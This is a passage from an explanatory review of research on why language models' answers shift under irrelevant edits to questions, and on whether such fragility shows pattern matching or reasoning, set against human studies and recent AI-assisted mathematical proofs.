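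A model's tokenizer also affects its robustness to altered text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. The model whose tokenizer splits text into bytes, which in English are usually single letters, was substantially more robust than those with standard tokenizers. It had also trained on less text, because every model received the same number of tokens and a byte usually covers less text than a standard token. The researchers report the same pattern at other model sizes.

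Tokenization does little to explain why changes in order alter answers. Shuffling the premises of a logic problem leaves nearly every token intact, but it lowered every model's rate of valid proofs in Chen's test. Swapping one common name for another may also replace only a single token.

### Words already in the prompt

Models are also more likely to use a token in an answer if it has already appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They had models complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with and without extra text in front. The extra text could be a related fact ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated fact, a false statement or a single random word. In all four cases, the words in the extra text became more probable. False statements had a stronger effect than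 true ones, so this copying depends partly on meaning, even though it looks automatic.

The extra text could make the distracting words 10 to 100 times as probable, but their probability without it was typically only between 0.001% and 0.1%. In questions about capital cities, the extra text moved the distracting capital from an average rank of about 1,757 in Llama 3.1 8B's predictions to about 38, while the correct capital remained first. Based on the average scores that Niu and colleagues report, the correct capital was typically about 47,000 times as probable as the distracting one without the extra text, and about 2,200 times as probable with it.

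Entrainment is therefore likely to change an answer only when the model was already close to choosing something else. It could explain why asking "could the answer be around 175" changes an answer, since that question puts a wrong answer in the prompt. It only partly explains the kiwi problem, because the wrong total of 185 doesn't appear in the question. Entrainment might make a model more likely to use the 5 in a calculation, but not to subtract it. It doesn't explain why swapping names changes answers, since each name appears in its own version of the prompt.

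The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one being processed. An automatic search looked for a small set of heads that, when switched off, would most increase the right answer's lead over the distracting one. It found 36 for capital cities. With those heads off, the distracting capital stayed at around 1,290th place on new questions even when the prompt mentioned it. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by at most three points.

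This is good evidence that a few heads do much of the copying, but it isn't a general remedy. The search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 15 types of fact. Niu and colleagues also tested only short factual questions, on models with up to 13 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the same heads cause errors in arithmetic problems with distractors.

### Where two versions diverge inside a model

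In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) traced the effect of small edits through three open models. They made 677 matched pairs from GSM8K, 341 with new names and 336 with reworded numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip only when a model solved the original and failed the altered version.

Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The logit lens turns the hidden state at a given layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. Activation patching copies hidden states from the run on the original question into the run on the altered one, to test whether this restores the right answer.

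| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flip rate, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flip rate, reworded numbers | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Number of layers | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Layer of first divergence, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Layer of first divergence, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Errors corrected by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
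| Errors corrected by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The flip rates are hard to believe. In the tokenization study, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 87.3% of GSM8K questions. If it did as well on these originals, a flip rate of 39.6% would mean it solved at most about 60% of the reworded versions, even if it corrected all its earlier errors. Writing "5 dollars" would then have lowered its accuracy by at least 27 points, while splitting the whole question into unfamiliar tokens lowered it by only 6. The digit doesn't change, so number tokenization isn't an obvious explanation.

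The scoring may be at fault. The models had to write their answer after a marker, and a question containing "5 dollars" might lead a model to write "10 dollars" where the scoring program required "10". This is a guess, but Han and colleagues don't report checking for it, and Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring can produce large false differences between prompts.

The layer results depend on the same marking. On average, the predictions for the two versions first differed about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in stable pairs. The gap is statistically significant but too small to identify which pairs will flip. Used to predict flips, it had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second measure, how consistently the difference grows from layer to layer, reached 0.68 for Mistral but only 0.59 for Llama and 0.56 for Qwen. In Mistral, the difference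 between the two predictions was 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because a pair with two different answers must end in different predictions.

Patching gave the clearest contrast between models. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's errors pass through a narrow part of the network, while those of Mistral and Qwen are spread across many layers. They also found that switching off one component of one layer at a time corrected up to 29 of Qwen's 60 errors, although patching had corrected none. But that count comes from trying one type of component in each of 28 layers, so each error had 28 chances to become a right answer. Ruling out luck would require a comparison with ordinary wrong answers.

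None of the repairs worked well. One method added the average difference between the hidden states for original and altered questions, which corrected 12.2% of Llama's errors. Another retrained Llama's layers 3 to 5 and corrected 11.3%. An attempt to edit Qwen's weights mostly produced malformed answers. Patching could restore most of Llama's right answers, but it has the advantage of using hidden states from the original version of the same question, which a deployed model wouldn't have.

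### Which correct answers are fragile

A model's general reliability isn't a good guide to which of its correct answers a small edit to the question will change. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.4% to 90.5% and Llama 3 8B's from 30.0% to 26.6%. The drops were similar even though repeated runs of the same question disagreed about 5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 45% for Llama. With around 140 questions per model, either drop could be partly due to chance.

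The shuffling tests on Qwen3-8B showed that confidence in the individual answer is more informative, at least when the edit reorders the options. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tried to predict fragility on open-ended competition mathematics from how difficult a problem appears to the model.

The organisers of one competition altered each problem in seven ways. They considered only answers that a model always got right on the original problem. They labelled an answer "robust" if no type of alteration lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and "spurious" if any type lowered it by at least 25.

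Ishraq and colleagues measured how many tokens one small reasoning model wrote on 497 other olympiad problems. For each of the contest's four small models, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates this length from the model's hidden states as it reads a problem. They classified problems with a short predicted length as robust. They trained the probes without robustness labels, but set the cut-offs using each model's share of robust answers, which they learned by submitting the same answer for every problem to the leaderboard.

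| Prediction method | Correct out of 34 labelled cases |
|---|---|
| Same answer every time for each model | 18 |
| Length of the problem's text | 24 |
| Probe for difficulty | 28 |

The probe did best on these 34 cases, but the researchers had used the same cases to decide that easy problems should count as robust. On the contest's hidden cases for the small models, the probe got 10 of 14 right, compared with 9 for constant answers. In a second track, which added a larger model that the probe didn't cover, 14 of 21 predictions were right, compared with 12 for constant answers. On a separate set of 137 mathematics problems, answers to easier problems were instead more fragile.

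The reversal is probably related to what the labels measure. One of the seven alterations adds a premise that contradicts the problem, so the correct response is to report that it has no solution. In the small sample of olympiad problems where the researchers could tell which alteration decided the label, it was most often this one and seldom a surface change. In a separate test with contradictory premises, one of the models identified the contradiction in none of 274 attempts. On the other set, moving a problem to a new domain decided most labels. A probe that does well on the olympiad problems may therefore be predicting whether a model will miss a contradiction rather than whether a new name will change its answer.

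This may also explain why models in the contest agreed so closely. When two small models had labels for the same problem, the labels matched in all 20 pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiments, however, the fragile questions were almost completely different for each model. Missing a contradiction seems to depend on the problem, while sensitivity to meaningless text depends on the model. Nobody has shown that one method can predict both.

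### Training models to ignore the surface

Training a model on several versions of each problem can make it more consistent. Han and colleagues took a more direct approach when they retrained Llama, adding a penalty when the hidden states for the two versions differed, but this corrected few errors. Training with distractors has worked better on problems of the same kind. A model can also be taught to write a solution that doesn't contain the original numbers.

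Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind in *AbstRaL*. For the pencil question, it would replace 3, 4 and 5 with the symbols in0, in1 and in2. The model would list the smaller questions it needs to answer, then write out0 = in0 × in1 and out1 = out0 − in2. A program would extract these equations, put the numbers back and calculate 7. The equations are the same whatever numbers the question uses.

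Training starts with worked examples in this format and continues with reinforcement learning. The model gets one reward if its equations lead to the right answer and another that grows as they get closer to the reference equations. The table compares this with ordinary prompting and, for the larger model, with reinforcement learning on the same problems in their usual form. The last four rows use questions from GSM-Plus, another set of altered GSM8K questions, along with the original versions.

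| Questions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, prompting | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, AbstRaL | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, prompting | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, ordinary training | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, AbstRaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic's 100 originals | 38.0% | 44.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| With new names and numbers | 34.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| All GSM8K originals | 42.4% | 46.7% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| With changed numbers | 34.8% | 46.7% | 84.1% | 86.0% | 89.1% |
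| Reworded | 43.6% | 46.3% | 90.5% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| With a distractor | 22.7% | 36.5% | 76.3% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

The very small model improved on everything. For the larger one, the gap between the 100 originals and their new versions shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8, but 4 points of that 6.5-point reduction came from doing worse on the originals. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training may have reduced the model's reliance on questions it had seen before. The new format may also make some problems harder to solve. A loss of four questions out of 100 could be chance, but the model also lost 2.6 points on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, so the training probably did make it worse at them.

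Abstraction raised accuracy on problems with changed numbers by 3.1 points more than ordinary training did, but by only 0.8 points more on problems with distractors. When the researchers removed the list of smaller questions and the step of quoting the relevant facts from the solutions, the larger model's accuracy on problems with distractors fell from 82.3% to 66.8%.

With worked examples alone and no reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 78.5% of the GSM-Symbolic versions, 9 percentage points fewer than with prompting. The model did almost as well without the outside tools as with them, solving 90.0% when it handled every step itself.

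The full training also improved performance on some other tasks. The larger model's score on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, but its score on harder competition mathematics barely changed. Gao and colleagues trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether a leading model would benefit from the method.

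## Whether these failures show shallow pattern matching

Rare words, awkward tokens and copying help explain why an irrelevant change alters an answer, but they don't settle whether the model was reasoning. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues concluded that models mostly weren't. They call models "not yet genuine reasoners" in their paper's title and attribute most of the progress on reasoning tasks to token bias "rather than genuine advances in reasoning capabilities". They also suspect that solved examples and requests for step-by-step working only lead models to imitate reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly hypothesized that current models can't reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

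The strength of that claim depends on what counts as replicating. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the process goes beyond memorised words and that models can match "more abstract reasoning steps". But a pupil who learned last week to multiply boxes by pencils and subtract, and does it today with new numbers, also matches abstract steps to a new case. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, though they don't say how different a problem must be from earlier ones to qualify. If replicating means that models can only replay solutions they have seen, a single new solution would refute the claim. The claim is much harder to test if replicating includes recombining familiar steps, and it may then describe a good deal of human problem-solving too.

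### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from fragility to pattern matching needs four premises:

1. The change was irrelevant to the correct answer.
2. The change altered the model's answers by more than chance would.
3. A system that reasoned would not have changed its answers in this way.
4. What holds for the tested models holds for language models in general.

The conclusion is that language models match patterns and do not reason.

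Few results satisfy both of the first two premises. Many of the largest drops came from changes that are arguably relevant. GPT-4o's drop on GSM-NoOp almost disappeared when researchers kept only the statements that another model classified as irrelevant, and the celebrity questions can be read in a way that makes the name matter. Simply changing a name in an arithmetic problem is much more clearly irrelevant, but the average effect was small, and Ivanova and colleagues found that chance could explain most of the drops on GSM-Symbolic.

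Some results do pass both tests. Moving every correct answer to option A sharply raised Llama 2 7B's score, and shuffling the premises of a logic problem made GPT-4 Turbo write fewer valid proofs. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish shifted answers to particular questions in models from 2026, even after they subtracted random variation. These results are a better starting point than the kiwi problem for arguing that fragility shows shallow pattern matching.

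The fourth premise is not true in general. Even in Mirzadeh's own study, GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point on GSM-Symbolic. Reordering the options changed GPT-6.1 Sol's answers no more often than asking the same question again did. A narrower conclusion, about a specific model and kind of question, would not need this premise.

The remaining premise, the third, matters most to the argument. Jiang and colleagues assume that a reasoner's only errors are slips that fall at random on the original and altered versions, but slips can have causes that make them more common in one version. Someone who understands multiplication but is unsure of the seven times table will make more mistakes in versions that contain sevens. A tester could predict her errors from the numbers, which is enough to count as token bias, even though she reasons throughout.

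### How people do on similar tests

People can reason, so their mistakes directly test the third premise. About 85% of them fail the Linda problem. They also do better at logic when the content is believable, which is especially awkward for Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues open their paper by noting that models reason better when a problem's content supports the right conclusion, and they argue that valid reasoning would show no such correlation. One of the studies they cite for the correlation later added human participants, who showed it too.

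*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared five models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, with 985 people in the UK. The researchers wrote new questions for three tasks, and each person answered one question per task.

The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The second is correct, even though it sounds odd.

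In the next task, people and models judged whether an argument was valid. One example argues that because all students read and some readers write essays, some students write essays. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the same form but makes the conclusion hard to believe. Both arguments are invalid for the same reason as the one about roses. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

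The hardest was a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks it, but most people choose D and 3. The puzzle becomes much easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. People see at once that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

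| Task | Effect of content on people | Effect of content on the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a comparison | Not significant | Not significant in any |
| Judging an argument | More accurate when belief and logic agree | The same in all five |
| Checking a rule with cards | More accurate with realistic rules | The same in three, borderline in two |

The card puzzle was hard for everyone. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a guess would be right one time in six, and overall they did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. In an earlier study, even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version.

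Mathematicians can reason even though their reasoning depends on content, so such dependence doesn't show that a system can't reason. The third premise is therefore false for believable and unbelievable content. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

People and models could share this weakness but reach their answers through different processes. On the card puzzle, people tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often than people did, and more often picked a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F. The models may have copied human mistakes from human writing. Or people and models may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which is useful to assume outside logic tests. Lampinen and colleagues leave the question open. Their models had to answer without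 writing out any steps, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning models.

Irrelevant numbers mislead people too. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. But these people were guessing at a fact they didn't know, which is quite different from subtracting the small kiwis in a grade-school arithmetic problem.

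There is little evidence on how people handle plain surface changes, but it favours people over models. Adding a distracting sentence lowered the scores of Jia and Liang's human readers by 3.4 points and those of one of the better systems of 2017 by about 33. Lampinen's study can't provide a human flip rate because each person saw only one version of a task. It seems unlikely that many people would lose track of the pencils because Maria was renamed Tomasz or because a page of gibberish came first, so the third premise is more plausible for changes like these. In their survey, Song and colleagues draw a related distinction between errors that people would normally avoid and biases that models share with people. The errors that people would avoid are better evidence that the models lack something.

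Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student with genuine understanding wouldn't show such variation when names change, but the main text reports no test of any students. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Real students may well behave as Mirzadeh and colleagues expect, and a short test in a school could check this.

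### Competence and performance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies an old distinction from linguistics to comparisons of humans with machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to show that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but knows the past tense of "swim", whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

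Psychologists separate competence from performance by removing obstacles that might hide what a subject knows. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But when researchers showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, so they evidently did expect things to fall, and poor control of their hands had hidden this. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees lack the competence for language and not just the means to express it.

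Firestone was writing about image recognition, but the same procedure works for text. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o failed at least 90% of the new problems modelled on the Linda problem. With three solved examples, it got nearly all of them right, so it could apply the rule once the task was clear. OpenAI's o1 behaved more like Nim on the altered school problems in RoR-Bench. When it was told that the problem contained no misprint, it recovered only about a fifth of the points it had lost.

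Defenders can also use the distinction to excuse any failure by suggesting one more obstacle that nobody has removed. Removing an obstacle can also give the model the knowledge it lacked, as Jiang and colleagues' strong hint did by stating the rule. A performance explanation is convincing only if someone names the obstacle and shows that the model succeeds once it is removed, without help on the method.

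A model's errors can still do harm. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a dose has to rely on the answer it gives, even if it might be capable of a better one. Firestone accepts that strange failures are a problem for anyone who wants to use these systems, apart from what they reveal about the systems' similarity to human minds. Human mistakes are also easier to plan for, because a second doctor may well catch the first one's error, while a second copy of the same model is more likely to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues found that ambiguous wording didn't predict which questions gibberish would affect, so a user has little warning. Song and colleagues note that a bias developers have reduced in one setting often returns in another.

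### Rival accounts and how to tell them apart

Shallow pattern matching is one explanation of the failures. The table separates its most testable form, memorised answers, from three alternatives.

| Account | When an edit should change the answer | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | When the original question was in the training data | The original's answer or its steps |
| Sound reasoning with execution errors | When a step becomes longer or more awkward, in new and familiar questions alike | The right method with a slip in it |
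| Reasonable interpretation | When a reader would have some reason to take the question differently | A correct answer to the other reading |
| A mixture | It depends on the model and the question | It varies |

A tester can separate memory from execution errors by making the same kind of edit to familiar questions and to unpublished ones of similar difficulty. Suppose new numbers lower a model's score from 95% to 85% on the familiar questions and from 87% to 85% on the unpublished ones. Harder arithmetic should affect both sets about equally, so it explains roughly 2 points of the 10-point drop on the familiar questions. Memory is the likely source of the other 8.

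Huang and colleagues' test of MetaMath-13B comes close to this design. The model's score fell sharply on altered problems from the benchmark's training portion but not on those from the test portion. Memorization is by far the best explanation for that difference. It can't explain o1-preview's results in the same study, because that model's score didn't drop.

A calculator tests for execution errors more directly. Phi-2's large gain on the new GSM-Symbolic questions when it could write Python fits this account.

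Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the failures involve more than slips, because accuracy falls faster than the number of steps grows. Their phone-call problem allows a rough check. The original takes four calculations, and the version with an extra price takes seven. If Phi-3.5-mini's score of 82.1% reflects four steps with equal and independent chances of success, each step succeeds 95.2% of the time. The chance of getting seven steps right would then be 0.952⁷, or 71%. The model scored 64.8% on problems with an extra clause, so a constant slip rate would account for about two thirds of the fall. The phone-call problem may not be typical, and slips may become more common as a solution gets longer. Even so, a steeper fall is only weak evidence for pattern matching.

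The interpretation account predicts that a model will recover if the prompt rules out the other reading, and that people will make the same "mistake". These predictions fit the results well on GSM-NoOp but poorly on RoR-Bench, where the assurance helped most models even less than it helped o1.

A mixture of causes fits this record best, since memory explains one model's failures, arithmetic another's and ambiguity a third's. But a mixture can explain any result afterwards, so it becomes a real theory only if someone states in advance which cause applies to which questions. The most useful experiment would take familiar and unpublished questions, edit both, and test each with and without a calculator and with and without a sentence that removes any ambiguity. Nobody appears to have run all of this on the same questions.

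Some failures don't fit neatly into any of the first three accounts. Adding gibberish to a question leaves the question itself intact, so a model should still be able to recall a memorised answer. The gibberish also adds no steps and nothing to interpret. Song and colleagues describe a possible source of order effects. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which may favour some orders over others whatever the training data contained. A model could therefore be sensitive to order even on a problem unlike any it had seen.

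### New mathematics as evidence

A model that could only replay known solutions could not solve an open problem. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he believed this was true even for the best possible arrangements.

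The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains that this adds a factor of 2^0.014, or about 1%, each time the number of points doubles. The conjecture ruled out any gain that keeps compounding, even one this small.

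Nine mathematicians checked the proof and commented on it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Sawin explains why people had missed the idea. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The obvious next step is to pick a richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Any system you pick gives Erdős's bound again, so there seems to be no reason to try others. The model instead kept the size fixed and used a sequence of increasingly rich systems.

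This refutes the narrow reading of Mirzadeh's hypothesis, at least for this model. The training data can't have contained the solution, and most of what mathematicians had written about the problem suggested that Erdős was right. A model that recalled their view would have tried to prove it. According to Arul Shankar, another of the nine, the model spent most of its chain of thought looking for a counterexample. The model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics. It reached a novel goal by logical steps, as Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition of reasoning requires.

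The broad reading is still tenable, but it is less informative than it seemed, because skilled recombination of known methods also describes plenty of good human mathematics. Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, because much of the material was already in the literature. Thomas Bloom credits the model with great patience and a wide knowledge of techniques. Shankar is more generous and writes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". All three descriptions are compatible with skilled recombination.

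Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, also disputes the pattern-matching view, arguing that very good prediction requires some understanding. Critics sometimes call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it is trained to predict the next token. Williamson, a mathematician, asks readers to predict a missing symbol in a proof from a geometry textbook. The surrounding paragraph shows only that the symbol probably names a point, but a reader who follows the geometry can be almost certain which point it is.

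The argument shows that prediction and understanding aren't opposites. But it applies only to a system that predicts very well on the tokens where understanding matters, and a model can predict very well on average while failing on some of them. A small example that Williamson mentions may be stronger evidence. Researchers trained a network to add whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then examined how it worked internally. It had developed a method based on the Fourier transform, which shows that learning from examples can produce a procedure, not only stored answers.

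Sceptics now raise different objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, responded to a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might exploit the fact that computers can check proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its method or failure rate. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372, about 9% of them, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

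In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. That is a fair point about credit, but it doesn't apply to the unit distance proof, which the model produced without human help. Marcus's doubt about generality is more serious, because mathematics has an unusually clear test of success compared with fields such as medical advice.

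Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) features the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on why AI doesn't think or reason "like humans". An AI system could prove new theorems by reasoning in an unfamiliar way, so such proofs don't contradict her view. The magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled".

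A new theorem is also weak evidence about whether a model is stable on ordinary questions, because a research result needs only one successful attempt, while robustness depends on typical and worst ones. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With 100 attempts and a reliable way to check proofs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Someone who asks once, with no way to check the answer, has only a 1% chance of getting a correct solution. In one Google DeepMind project, an agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, thinks AI may have an edge in long and treacherous arguments, but adds in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*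 that this is "not yet robustly true".

The same model can be sensitive to how a problem is presented and still solve hard problems. In late 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine reports that the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make it treat the problem as easier than it was. Their first apparent success was on a problem that Erdős had settled himself in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Whether a problem is open doesn't change its mathematics, but it is a reasonable clue to its difficulty, and people may also give up sooner on open problems. Two users' experience is only anecdotal evidence, but the effect would be easy to test with matched pairs of prompts.
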